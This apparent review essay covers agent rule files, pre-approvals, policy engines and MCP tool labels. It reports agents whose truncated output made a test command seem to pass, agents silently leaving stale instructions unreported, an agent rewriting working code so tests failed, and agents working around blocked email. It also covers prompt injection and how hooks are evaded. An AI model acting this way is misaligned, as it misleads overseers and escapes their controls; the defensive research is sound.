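References that were right when written also mostly stayed right. Over a median of 1.7 months, 2.6% went stale because someone moved or deleted the file or folder they pointed to. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of these, mostly in the same commit that changed the code. References they didn't fix right away tended to stay wrong, and those still unfixed when the study ended had been wrong for a median of 59 days.

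Treude and Baltes, whose work Ghimire and Damian build on, flagged possibly stale references in 23.0% of 356 repositories. This sounds more pessimistic, but the figure counts any repository with at least one suspect reference, even if nearly all its references are fine. They also checked the names of elements inside the code instead of files and folders.

Rules about what the code may do were much less accurate. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a project may use which other parts or libraries, like the shop's rule about the `currency` library, and confirmed that 33 (18%) were already broken when they were written. In 26 of those cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first rule file. One rule banned importing a library called MUI because "we are actively removing it", when the code imported it in 132 places. That number later fell to 74, so the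 rule was a plan that the team was slowly carrying out. In another project, the code used a banned Go library 107 times, and that number didn't change.

These rules still match what the people who wrote them want, so they aren't stale in the usual sense, but the code doesn't fully follow them yet. An agent that finds a rule and 107 counterexamples can't tell whether the rule is a goal for the code or is out of date unless the file includes an explanation.

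Other rules may never have fitted the project because someone copied them from another one. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) found that 10.1% of agent configuration files in a sample of public repositories were exact duplicates of files in unrelated repositories. If the original author corrects a mistake, it remains in the copies, as happened with the outdated crawler names that site owners copied into robots.txt.

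### Six weeks in one repository

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded everything that went wrong in a personal repository of notes and small programs, which three AI agents edited daily. Of the 118 failures, 48 were stale documentation, the largest category. However, 35 of those 48 came from one day when the owner had AI models audit the whole repository. Without that day, stale documentation accounts for 13 of 83 failures. Most of the outdated statements had evidently caused no trouble that anyone noticed.

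Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested the audits on an old copy of the repository with 47 known stale statements. One run of the best model found about half, and three runs together found 30. Nine runs by three models all missed the same 12. The list slightly favored the audits, since an earlier AI audit had found 22 of the 47. But at least 93% of the problems each run reported were real, so the owner wasted little time on false alarms.

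The models were best at spotting statements that contradicted another file, such as a wrong schedule or a path that no longer existed. Five statements could be recognized as wrong only from the repository's history, and the models found just two of them. A rule that is no longer needed is likely to be hard to find too, because no other file contradicts it.

### What agents do with a stale instruction

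Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, took three real instructions that had gone out of date and had survived between 2 and 13 later edits of their files. They gave two models bugs to fix in the same projects, with the instruction left stale, corrected or removed, in 732 runs altogether. The table shows how many runs used the outdated path:

| Instruction | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
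|---|---|---|---|
| A command that runs tests in a folder that has moved | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component, in a folder that has moved | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| The location of a file that has moved | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The stale file location did no harm because none of the tasks needed that file. With the other two instructions, agents nearly always recovered within a few steps and fixed the bug anyway. The stale test command added about two steps per run for one of the models, and there was no detectable difference elsewhere.

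Most worryingly, the agents shortened the outdated test command's output in a way that hid its error code, so the command appeared to succeed although no tests had run. In 19 of one model's 40 runs, the first check of the repair ran no tests.

Agents are well placed to notice a stale instruction, but they rarely reported one. The agent mentioned the problem in its final message to the user in only 21 of the 133 runs that used an outdated path. No agent corrected the file or suggested that somebody should. Their task was to fix a bug, so this isn't disobedience, but the next agent will run into the same line. Deleting the instruction was worse than correcting it. Some agents guessed the old folder even when the file didn't mention it. The model that had lost two steps to a stale test command lost about as many working out how to run the tests when it was given no command.

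A wrong path in a rule file eventually produces an error, but a wrong coding convention may not, and agents then follow it. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the rule file called for one convention and all the existing code used another. With no further guidance, the agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

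Xu and Wu think this happens because the rule file reaches the model as a user instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output so that a malicious web page can't take control of an agent. The same training gives an outdated line in a rule file priority over the code.

One remedy is to add a sentence to the user's personal rule file that tells the agent to follow the existing code when code and documentation disagree, and to report the conflict. With this sentence, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Agents reported the conflicts they found in every run, so the team would also know which lines to correct.

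But in all 40 projects, the rule file was wrong, not the code. In the project that was removing MUI, an agent following the same sentence would keep using MUI, because 132 places in the code did. If the shop's file forbids logging customers' card numbers and some old code logs them, the agent should follow the file. The sentence works for lines that describe the code but is risky for lines meant to change it. Xu and Wu draw this distinction in their advice to model developers but leave it out of their sentence.

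### Prose rules and automatic checks

Some rules can become programs that check each commit before it is made and reject it if, for example, a new file imports the `currency` library. Sharma's tool ContextCov turns written instructions into such checks, and it raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%, according to Hassanzadeh Aliabadi.

A check also tests the rule itself. Any of the 33 rules that were broken from the start would have failed at once as a check, and whoever wrote it would have had to list the exceptions or admit that the rule described a plan. A check that later becomes too strict blocks somebody's work, so that person looks into it, whereas a prose rule that is too strict may only make the agent's work a little worse.

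Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tried to find out which old fixes were still needed by replaying five past failures on a newer model, each with and without its fix:

| Past failure | Fix | Failed without the fix | Failed with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old totals in the documentation | Automatic check | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 2 runs |
| Quoting a decision that had since been reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
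| Using a forbidden dash in a letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved notes with a reset command | Hook | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task takes | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

The check on totals was clearly still useful. The written rule about reversed decisions may now be unnecessary, since the model looked up the latest decision without it. The project and the rule haven't changed, but a better model no longer makes the mistake. The firewall lists didn't go stale this way. Nothing in the file shows that a rule is no longer needed, so Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests recording which model each rule was for and retesting it after an upgrade.

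The result in the last row is an accident of the experiment. A separate rule told agents to put off optional work when a deadline was close, and the old copies of the repository contained deadlines that looked close on the day of the test. An older model did attempt the task, and it overestimated in two of three runs with the written rule and two of three without it.

Replaying all 30 sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. But three runs can't show that a safety rule is unnecessary. If an agent would delete a backup in one session out of 100, there is a 97% chance (0.99³) that three test sessions pass without a deletion. None of the runs reached the dangerous reset command, so they don't show whether the hook that blocks it is still needed.

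Hooks have their own faults. This one matched certain words in a command, so it blocked a harmless edit that only quoted the forbidden command and missed the real command if other options came before the word "reset".

### Root files and nested files

Large projects can split their rules across several files. The root file applies to the whole repository, while a nested file applies only to work in its subfolder. Many agents can also load a skill, which is a set of instructions for one kind of task, when they need it.

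In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, the root file grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks. The owner then added a check that limited its size, and it shrank to 1,435 words by the end of the study. The rules mostly moved to nested files and skills. Including those, the total rose from 4,921 words to a peak of 17,366. A manual clean-up removed a third of the text, but the total was still 15,122 words at the end, with less than a tenth in the root file.

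The limit saved the agents from reading everything in every session, but we can't tell from word counts whether the rules stayed more accurate in their new places. One clear advantage of a nested file is that deleting the folder also deletes its rules. Moving the folder, however, can leave its rules out of date. If the shop kept its test command in a file inside `tests/payments`, the file would move with the tests, but the command would still name the old folder. A person reviewing the project's rules would also have more files to open and would be less likely to notice conflicts between them.

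### Approvals given in advance

Agents normally ask for permission before running a command, and users get tired of answering. Users approve 93% of these requests, according to an Anthropic engineering post that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites. To stop the interruptions, a developer can approve a kind of command in advance.

Suppose the shop's developer is tired of approving one Python script and adds the entry `Bash(python:*)` to the settings. The agent can now run any Python program without asking, including one it has just written. As with Alice and the staff group, the requests stop, so nobody has a reason to look at the entry again.

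Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, scanned 2,660 public agent setups for broad approvals of this kind and for unpinned tools. A tool is unpinned if the settings name the package to download but not its version, so that the agent may get different code next month under the same name. They found at least one of these problems in 409 setups, or 15.4%:

| Problem | Setups | Share |
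|---|---|---|
| Unpinned tool package | 260 | 9.8% |
| Broad approval in a skill | 101 | 3.8% |
| Broad approval in the settings | 67 | 2.5% |
| Any of these | 409 | 15.4% |

Unpinned tools make up most of the total, and only 165 setups (6.2%) had a broad approval of either kind. About a quarter of the setups that connected to outside tools through MCP, the usual protocol, had an unpinned tool. Pinning a tool to one version stops unreviewed code from getting in, but it also blocks security updates until somebody changes the version number, much like the hashes on web scripts.

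The scan covered what the files declare, not what agents did with it. It also can't distinguish forgotten approvals from deliberate ones. Approvals that developers keep only on their own computers don't appear in public repositories, so the true share of agents with an overly broad approval could be quite a bit higher.

Even experts can misread these settings. Kapner and colleagues first counted approvals for the file-search program `find` as dangerous because `find` can start other programs. They repeated the mistake in a second, separate check. Claude Code still requires approval before `find` does this, and correcting the mistake removed 62 findings. What an approval allows depends on both the entry and the agent software, so a software update could widen it without any change to the file.

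In Claude Code, approvals in a skill lapse when the user sends the next message, and the skill has to be used again to renew them. An approval in the settings stays until someone deletes it.

### Few of the rules concern safety

Most rules in these files are about writing code. Cai and colleagues sorted 7,310 rules from 83 projects, and only 290 (4.0%) concerned security. Most of those were about making the product secure, for example by building database queries safely, rather than about what the agent may do. Another 79 rules (1.1%) dealt with the agent's use of tools. A broader group of 414 (5.7%) covered its behavior, which includes stopping when something goes wrong but also checking facts before stating them. The three groups together make up 10.7% of the rules, and the share that concerns safety must be well below that. About half of the projects had a single contributor, so larger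 companies may differ.

Explicit limits seem to be rarer still. Madatha found that fewer than 1% of 6,145 agent configuration files declared what the agent was permitted to do, compared with 33% of the files that control automated jobs on GitHub. The comparison is rough because it relies on 31 confirmed cases and a file-reading program that Madatha calls fragile.

Developers also seldom revise their security rules. About 7% of these rules changed during the period that Cai and colleagues studied, compared with 39% of rules about business logic. About 13 of the roughly 21 changes to security rules were deletions. The researchers suspect that such rules are often too vague for a model to apply sensibly, and that developers drop them and rely on testing tools instead. That may well be the right decision in some projects. But if the shop's developer deletes the line about backups by mistake,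 nothing changes until an agent deletes a backup, whereas a missing test command is noticed the same day because the next agent has to hunt for the tests.

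## Central policy engines for AI agents

A hook can block a coding agent's command, but each project has its own hooks. A company with hundreds of agents may prefer a single policy engine that checks every agent's requests. Software between the agents and their tools, often called a gateway, sends each request to the engine, which allows or denies it. As with a hook, the decision does not depend on the model's reasoning.

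AWS sells a policy engine as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. Customers write the rules in a language called Cedar.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an office agent works for a project team of three: Ana and Ben, who are employees, and Chloe, an outside consultant. The agent may read the project's files and email the team. The company has these two Cedar rules about email:

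```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"office",
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource == Project::"atlas"
)
when { resource.team.containsAll(context.recipients) };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource
)
when { context.has_attachment && context.outside_recipient };
```

The permit rule lets the office agent send email for the Atlas project if every recipient is on the team. The forbid rule stops all agents from emailing attachments to people outside the company. "Principal" means whoever makes the request, and a rule that doesn't name one covers everyone. Another permit rule lets the office agent read any file in the project's folder.

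Suppose the agent tries to email the budget to Ana and Chloe:

1. The gateway intercepts the call and turns it into a request: the office agent wants to use send_email for Atlas.
2. The gateway adds facts. It takes the recipients and the attachment from the call, looks up the team in the staff directory, and works out from Chloe's address that she is outside the company.
3. The engine evaluates the rules. The permit rule matches because Ana and Chloe are both on the team, but the forbid rule matches too.
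4. The engine answers deny. AWS News Feed (2026), which summarizes the company's announcements, describes Cedar's principle as "default deny, forbid wins". A single forbid rule outweighs any number of permits, and the engine also denies any request that no rule permits.

Without the attachment, the email would go through. Unlike in a firewall's list, the order of the rules makes no difference.

### A renamed tool, a new tool and a departure

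Now the mail tool's developer renames send_email to send_message. Neither email rule matches the new name, so the agent can't email anyone, and Ana complains the same day. An administrator corrects the name in the permit rule, and email works again. But the forbid rule still contains the old name. It is now a dead rule, and the agent can send the budget to Chloe without anyone noticing.

The next week, the company adds a tool called share_file, which gives people access to a file through a link. The engine blocks it because no rule mentions it. But if an administrator had allowed the agent to do anything with files in the project's folder, instead of only reading them, the new tool would work from the first day, and the ban on email attachments wouldn't apply to it. If the engine then stopped the agent from emailing the budget to Chloe, the agent might well try sending her a link without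 being told to. Brooker (2026), an AWS engineer who works on agent safety and policy, argues that agents need policies because they are persistent and work around problems.

Finally, Ben leaves the project. The permit rule looks up the team in the staff directory, so the agent loses permission to email Ben as soon as someone updates the directory. If the rule had listed three email addresses instead, someone would have had to remember to remove Ben's.

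Default denial makes a big difference in the first two cases:

| Change | If the engine denies whatever no rule permits | If the engine allows whatever no rule forbids |
|---|---|---|
| The mail tool gets a new name | The agent can't send email until someone edits the permit rule | The agent can email any attachment to anyone |
| The file-sharing tool appears | The agent can't use it, unless a broad permit covers it | The agent can share files with anyone |
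| Ben leaves the team | The agent can email Ben until someone updates the directory | The agent can email Ben, as it can everyone else |

Default denial doesn't repair the forbid rule, though. A program could find the outdated name by comparing the rules with a current list of tools. This should be getting easier, because the July 2026 version of MCP requires each request to carry the tool's name in a header that a gateway can read (InfoQ, 2026). Alternatively, the company could put send_message and share_file in a group of tools that send data out, and forbid agents to use any tool in that group to send files outside the company. That rule would still work after a tool was renamed, but somebody would have to assign each new tool to the right group.

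AgentCore also hides tools that an agent isn't allowed to use, so that the agent doesn't waste time trying them. But an agent that never sees share_file won't request it, so the log won't contain a refusal that would suggest the policy needs updating. The company would depend on Ana to ask why the agent can't share files.

### Policies that last for one task

A policy that exists only for one task has little time to go stale. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a new policy for each task, based on the user's request. The rules, much like Cedar's, name tools and restrict how the agent may use them, and ordinary code enforces them.

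Suppose Ana asks the office agent to do everything on the to-do list in Ben's latest email. Progent might then proceed like this:

1. The initial policy only lets the agent find that email.
2. The list tells the agent to send Chloe a summary of the project's recent emails. The model proposes letting the agent read those emails and use the mail tool. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up Chloe's address, and the model restricts the mail tool to that address. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
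4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model falls for it and proposes adding the stranger's address, that is a widening and needs approval again.

A policy change is a narrowing if the old policy already allowed every tool call that the new one allows. Progent checks this with Z3, the program that SecGuru uses for firewalls, rather than letting the model that proposed the change decide. Replacing Chloe's address with Ana's would need approval because the new policy allows emails to Ana, which the old one blocked, even though the agent could still email only one person.

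Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data. With every widening of the policy approved automatically, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed about as many of their proper tasks as before. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each widening, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were widenings, so reviewing them wouldn't take much time. But users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its requests, so automatic approval may be closer to what many people would do.

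Most of the protection came from the initial policy, which reduced successful attacks to 2.5% without any updates. This suggests that a policy tailored to the task helps a lot even if nobody revises it.

Progent still has permanent rules. A company can write "generic" policies by hand that apply to every task. A generic policy overrides the task policy, whether it forbids a call or allows it. If a company once wrote a generic policy that let all its agents email anyone, they could still do so in every task, however narrowly the model wrote the task policy. A generic ban on send_email would also stop working if someone renamed the tool.

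### Policies regenerated when an app changes

Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, object to having language models write policies during a task, because the policies vary from one run to the next. When they had a model generate policies for the same functions several times, the average similarity was only about 0.76. In their system, CSAgent, developers prepare each app's policies in advance with a model's help, so every user gets the same policies and any corrections to them.

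CSAgent's policies depend on what the user is trying to achieve. For example, an agent clearing out temporary files may delete only old files in temporary folders, while an agent told to delete a particular file may do so if the file isn't critical to the system. A model matches the user's request to one of these purposes, and ordinary code then checks the conditions.

When an app changes, its developer can give CSAgent the code changes or a list of new features. CSAgent writes policies for new functions, regenerates those for modified functions and deletes those for removed functions. In the office example, it would replace the policy for the old mail tool and write one for share_file. But the regenerated policies could also differ from the old ones in ways unrelated to the update. Someone should check for this, which could be a lot of work, since the Android apps in the tests averaged 150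 policies each.

CSAgent also learns from its users. If it blocks an action and the user says the action should go ahead, it logs that the policy may be too strict. But users have to notice and report any action that it should have blocked, so the feedback is as one-sided as it was for file server administrators.

With CSAgent in place, 1.97%, 0.11% and 1.21% of attacks succeeded in three benchmarks. Gong and colleagues report that it blocked 99.36% of attacks on average, but they use the geometric mean of the success rates, which gives more weight to the best result. The ordinary average is 98.9%. The agents' success at their proper tasks fell by 9.33% on average. After one round of feedback, CSAgent blocked all the attacks in the benchmarks for command-line and Android agents. This shows that the policies can improve, but none of the tests involved updating an app, so they don't show how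 well CSAgent keeps policies current.

### Learning what a written policy means

Some company policies are ordinary prose that the agent has to interpret. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline policy that offers compensation to customers who complain about a delay "and want to change or cancel" their flight. The airline also wants to compensate customers who keep their booking, but an agent that follows the policy as written would refuse them. This rule was wrong from the start, but an agent would make the same kind of mistake with a rule that had gone stale.

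PolicyBank revises the agent's notes on when it may use each tool and leaves the written policy unchanged. Before deployment, a developer tests the agent and explains what it should have done differently. A second model then decides whether to add a note, change one or leave the notes as they are.

One of these corrections was too broad. The agent had refused to cancel an insured flight because the customer's reason wasn't health or weather, although the airline meant the insurance to cover other unforeseen circumstances too. After the correction, the agent also canceled a flight for a customer who had simply chosen not to travel. This resembles the administrators' over-broad repairs, but here a later test happened to include such a customer, and the developer's feedback led to a more precise note.

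On 21 airline tasks designed around such gaps, Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 1% of attempts without PolicyBank, 74% with it and 90% with clarifications written by people. When PolicyBank received only pass-or-fail results, without the developer's explanations, the success rate was 31%.

All three kinds of gap that Choi and colleagues studied make the agent too strict. For instance, the agent may treat a list of examples as complete or apply a ban that should have exceptions. The results therefore provide little evidence about rules that allow too much. PolicyBank also doesn't enforce anything, so the agent can still ignore a correct note.

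### Checking a revision before it takes effect

Whether a person or a model edits the policy, it helps to know what the edit will do. A tool like SecGuru can list the requests that one version allows and the other blocks, but this isn't enough if permissions can run out. Suppose the office agent has two permissions, each good for one use, and the engine always uses the first one that fits:

1. One email to Chloe.
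2. One email to Ana.

For example, an agent might have two permissions, one email to Chloe and one email to Ana, so it can email Ana and then Chloe. An administrator then widens the first permission to "one email to Chloe or Ana". When the agent emails Ana, the engine uses up the wider permission, and the email to Chloe fails because the remaining permission covers only Ana. Widening the permission has therefore blocked useful work and also let the agent email Ana twice, which it could not do before.

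Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, built a checker for revisions like this. It tracks how much of each permission remains under the old and new policies. It checks that the new policy would allow every call the old one would, and that the same holds for whatever call comes next. If so, every sequence of calls that used to work still works. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies the result. Raising a limit or adding a permission at the end of the list always passes.

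A revision that passes because it keeps all the old work possible can still be unsafe. For example, raising a limit from one email to two would pass, but it also allows a second email. Agenra therefore searches separately for forbidden sequences of calls, up to a chosen length. In one small example with six tools, the search took 0.8 seconds for sequences of up to six steps and 154 seconds for up to eight, so it wouldn't be practical for long tasks.

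To see what kinds of damage an edit can do, Shivakumar and colleagues altered policies systematically and analyzed 67 altered versions:

| Effect of the alteration | Policies |
|---|---|
| Allowed something forbidden | 5 |
| Blocked useful work | 22 |
| Both | 2 |
| No change in the analysis's answers | 31 |
| Agenra rejected the policy as invalid | 7 |

Of these policies, 24 blocked useful work and 7 allowed too much. In a real office, people would probably complain about most of the 24, so the 7 are more worrying. The proportions depend on which alterations the researchers chose, so they don't measure how often real edits go wrong. The 31 alterations that left the answers unchanged may still have had other effects, because the analysis only checked whether certain forbidden or useful sequences were possible.

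The researchers also wrote 51 revisions to test the checker. It approved all 21 that kept the old work possible and none of the 30 that didn't.

Only one revision came from a real application. In April 2026, Dyad, an open-source tool for building apps with AI, raised its limit on free messages from five to ten. Agenra approved the change, although its model of Dyad wasn't exact. For example, Dyad returns a failed message to the user's free allowance, and Agenra doesn't. Shivakumar and colleagues say it is still unknown how often real maintenance produces revisions that their checks can approve, and they suggest collecting changes from deployed agents to find out.

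### Rules that depend on earlier actions

The ban on attachments applies to each email separately, so it won't stop an agent that reads the budget and types the figures into a message. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a policy language for rules about sequences of actions. A company could use it to forbid an agent from emailing outsiders after opening the budget. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists other uses, such as limiting how often an agent calls a tool or requiring one call before another.

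Such rules need a reliable record of what the agent has done. InfoQ points out that companies also have to decide how long to keep this record, because it contains sensitive data. If a company deletes entries after 30 days, the engine can't take into account a file the agent read two months ago.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) attaches labels to data instead. In its main example, an agent uploads a harmless report to a website, copies a confidential list of servers into it, and uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because copying the list made the report confidential.

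It's often hard to tell from a command what it will do, so Tether first runs it on a temporary layer over the real files, holding back any network traffic and recording the system calls. If the rules allow everything the command did, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards them.

One rule about confidential data also covers copies that the agent makes later, whatever it calls them, so some of the upkeep is unnecessary. But the original labels come from a list of file names and folders, which somebody has to keep up to date.

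On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Given the same policy, Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each action, blocked 89.2% of the attacks and 3.5% of the harmless runs. This comparison favors Tether because it leaves out attacks that Tether can't detect, such as adding malicious code to a file that the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other required understanding the content.

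In 17 of the 74 false alarms, an agent had run something like a text search that opened every file, including secret ones. Tether treated the agent as having read the secrets and blocked what it did next.

A model proposed rules for the policy, the researchers tested them on benchmark runs, and they repeated this for several rounds until the policy no longer blocked too many harmless runs. A company with different files and habits would therefore probably see more false alarms at first. Sistla and colleagues mention that practical policies for SELinux, a security system for Linux, took about five years to develop.

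### The case for central control

AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* argues that companies should enforce security controls consistently across all their agents, instead of letting each team build its own. Suppose 20 teams run 300 agents, and the company decides that no agent may send customer data to a certain supplier. With a central engine, an administrator adds one forbid rule, and it applies to every agent's next request. An auditor can find the rule in one place, and a team can't cancel it by adding a permit. Sistla and colleagues proved that no local rule in Tether's language can override a policy the central team has made mandatory.

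Keeping the rules together also makes them easier to analyze. According to AWS News Feed, Cedar's tools can find conflicts and redundant rules. But using Cedar doesn't necessarily make a policy central. *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* (Jinno, 2026) tests a component that runs inside Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, and checks an agent's tool calls against Cedar rules. If 20 teams did this separately, the company would have 20 policies to maintain.

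A mistake in a central policy also affects every agent. If the ban on the supplier stays in force after the company signs a new contract with it, all 300 agents are affected, and no team can fix the problem without the central administrators. They may know little about the team's work and may be tempted to make a broad exception, like the administrators who granted too much access to files. They can also be too strict. Oso's *Securing Agents Without Defeating Their Purpose* describes companies that switch off the tool for sending email, or give all agents read-only access, and calls the results "impotent agents".

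Many advocates of policy engines also sell them. AWS charges for AgentCore, and Oso sells authorization software. Companies that want to control many agents have good reasons to use an engine, but vendors' claims that engines are easy to maintain deserve more caution. The benchmarks measure blocked attacks and completed tasks over short periods rather than tracking a company's policy over a year.

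### Facts the engine doesn't have

An engine's rules, like the attribute rules some companies use for employees, are only as current as the records they rely on. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* notes that companies often review employees' access every quarter, but argues that they have to limit access in real time when they run large numbers of short-lived agents. (Cloudflare, too, sells access control.) If someone takes a week to update the directory after Ben leaves, the office agent could send him hundreds of messages in the meantime, all allowed by the policy.

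Facts about tools can be wrong too. Shivakumar and colleagues registered a tool with Agenra but left out some of what it did, and Agenra allowed an undeclared deletion. The same could happen if a tool's developer added a feature without telling the central team.

One remedy is for the policy to take its facts from the thing the agent is working on. In an example from Oso, an agent that answers email may write only to people already in the conversation. The conversation supplies the list of allowed recipients, so nobody has to maintain one.

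Agenra can also get an address from a directory during the task. If a later lookup returns a different address, Agenra stops the agent from using either one for the rest of the task. This could block a legitimate email if Chloe has just changed her address, but she or Ana would probably ask where the email was. If the directory has had the wrong address all along, Agenra will let the agent send the email to that address.

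## Permissions attached to tools, data and tokens for AI agents

A policy engine relies on other people's records of which tools exist, what they do and who is on a team. A company can instead keep part of each permission with the thing it concerns. For the office agent that emails Ana, Ben and Chloe, a permission can refer to a resource, such as the project's budget or Ana's calendar, or depend on what the mail tool's publisher declares about the tool. The agent can also carry the permission in a token and present it with each request. The mail tool's publisher will know at once when the tool changes, but not when Ben leaves the project.

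### Subtracting what the agent has from what it needs

Agents often get access to all of an application or none of it. An agent asked to find time for a meeting may get access to the whole calendar, and could delete other events to make room. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) proposes permissions for individual resources instead.

With AC4A, an application's developer arranges its resources in a tree. A calendar might have years at the top, then months, then days. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action, as in "read June 2026", and covers everything below that place. The developer also writes a function that works out which permissions a request needs and another that subtracts one permission from another.

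Suppose Ana has let the agent read June 2026 and also July 1, and the agent asks for her events from June 29 to July 3:

1. AC4A intercepts the request. The calendar's function lists the permissions it needs, which are to read June 29, June 30, July 1, July 2 and July 3.
2. AC4A subtracts the permission for June, which leaves July 1, 2 and 3.
3. It subtracts the permission for July 1, which leaves July 2 and 3.
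4. The agent has no other permission to read the calendar, so AC4A denies the request and shows Ana the two missing days.

AC4A checks each action separately, so permission to read June doesn't let the agent add an event on June 29.

The administrators in Xu and colleagues' forum cases lacked feedback like this list of missing days. Ana can grant exactly two more days, or she can grant all of 2026 to avoid further interruptions. AC4A also has a mode called YOLO, in which a language model adds any missing permission and the agent tries again. Sharma and Grossman say this mode offers no security beyond a log of what happened.

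The developer can also cause over-grants by saving effort. If the calendar's function rounds every request to whole months, Ana has to grant all of July even if the agent requested only three days.

### Keeping the calendar's functions correct

Ana's permissions refer to days rather than tools, so they still apply if the developer renames a tool or the agent uses the calendar's website instead. Someone has to keep track of which resources each operation uses. The developer who changes an operation is well placed to do that, and one correction works for every customer.

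AC4A can't check whether the developer's function is correct. If the function lists only January for a request that also reads half of February, AC4A enforces the wrong list.

The paper's sample code shows how this could happen. Its calendar function chooses the action by searching the operation's name for words such as "create", "add" and "edit", and if it finds none, it requires only permission to read. "Delete" isn't among the words. If the developer later added an operation called delete_event, an agent with permission to read June's events could delete them. The code is only an illustration, but a real function could go stale in the same way.

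For websites, AC4A uses a file that links parts of the page to resources, and hides the parts an agent isn't permitted to see. Anything the file doesn't mention stays visible, so a redesign could expose a calendar to agents that have no permission to read it. Sharma and Grossman wrote a working file for Microsoft's Outlook calendar without Microsoft's help, so Microsoft's developers have no reason to update the file when they change the page. Sharma and Grossman call this kind of upkeep AC4A's most significant practical limitation.

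A permission can also come to cover more data as the tree grows. If the developer adds working hours below each day, everyone with permission to read a day can also read its working hours. Sharma and Grossman present this as an advantage because old permissions keep working, but Ana may never have meant to share her hours.

AC4A keeps a permission until someone removes it. An agent given permission to change one event could later use that permission to delete another event on the same day. Removing a permission doesn't always end the access, because a broader permission may still allow it.

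Sharma and Grossman tried AC4A on a tic-tac-toe game and on a flight booking that involved a calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. AC4A blocked the requests that went beyond the agent's permissions. The tests didn't include updates to the applications, so they show that AC4A can enforce permissions but not how much work it takes to keep them accurate.

### What publishers declare about their tools

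The tool protocol MCP has had four optional labels for tools since March 2025. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a publisher can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or reaching outside services. The application running the agent may then let read-only tools run without asking the user, and should ask before running a destructive one.

A tool's label is part of its definition, so a programmer who adds a way to delete files can update the label at the same time, as with a pledge in OpenBSD. But a program crashes if its pledge is too narrow, while a tool with a false label works normally.

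Many publishers leave the labels out. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the definitions of 98,291 tools from servers in the official MCP registry in July 2026 and found that 26% had no labels. One publisher had supplied 45% of the tools, all fully labeled, and 47% of the remaining tools had no labels. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 58.8% of 2,766 tools from a random sample of servers had no labels. In that sample, 72 servers had labels on every tool and 122 had labels on none.

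Trofimov and Novikov didn't run any of the tools, so their census doesn't show whether the labels are true. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked tools' source code, using language models for most of the reading. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run any command. An estimated 70% of destructive tools (uncertainty range 43% to 88%) had neither a "destructive" label nor a confirmation step of their own. Another 20% had the label but no confirmation step.

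Missing labels would do little harm if applications asked for approval before running any tool not marked as safe, because MCP treats an unlabeled tool as destructive. False labels would do more harm. Yao and colleagues calculated that even if every application followed this rule, in 5.4% of the combinations of a destructive tool and an application, the tool would still run without approval because its publisher had labeled it read-only or non-destructive. Including tools that their first search had missed raised this to at least 10.6%.

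Some of these labels may reflect disagreement about what "destructive" means. When two people rechecked a sample, they agreed with the language models on 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. In the other five cases, they thought the action was reversible or harmless.

### Who acts on the labels

Yao and colleagues also examined 41 open-source applications and developer toolkits that connect agents to MCP tools. In 39 of them, labeling a tool "destructive" did not affect whether a call needed approval. By default, 32 of these had no approval step for ordinary tool calls, and the other seven generally asked for approval whatever the label. Of the remaining two, OpenAI's Codex used the labels, and Qwen Code left the decision to a language model.

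A publisher who forgets the "destructive" label is therefore unlikely to hear about it. Publishers and application developers also rely on each other to ask the user for confirmation. One tool for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation step by default because, its developers write, "MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Another publisher's tool for deleting databases tries to ask the user, but deletes the database anyway if the application can't pass on the question.

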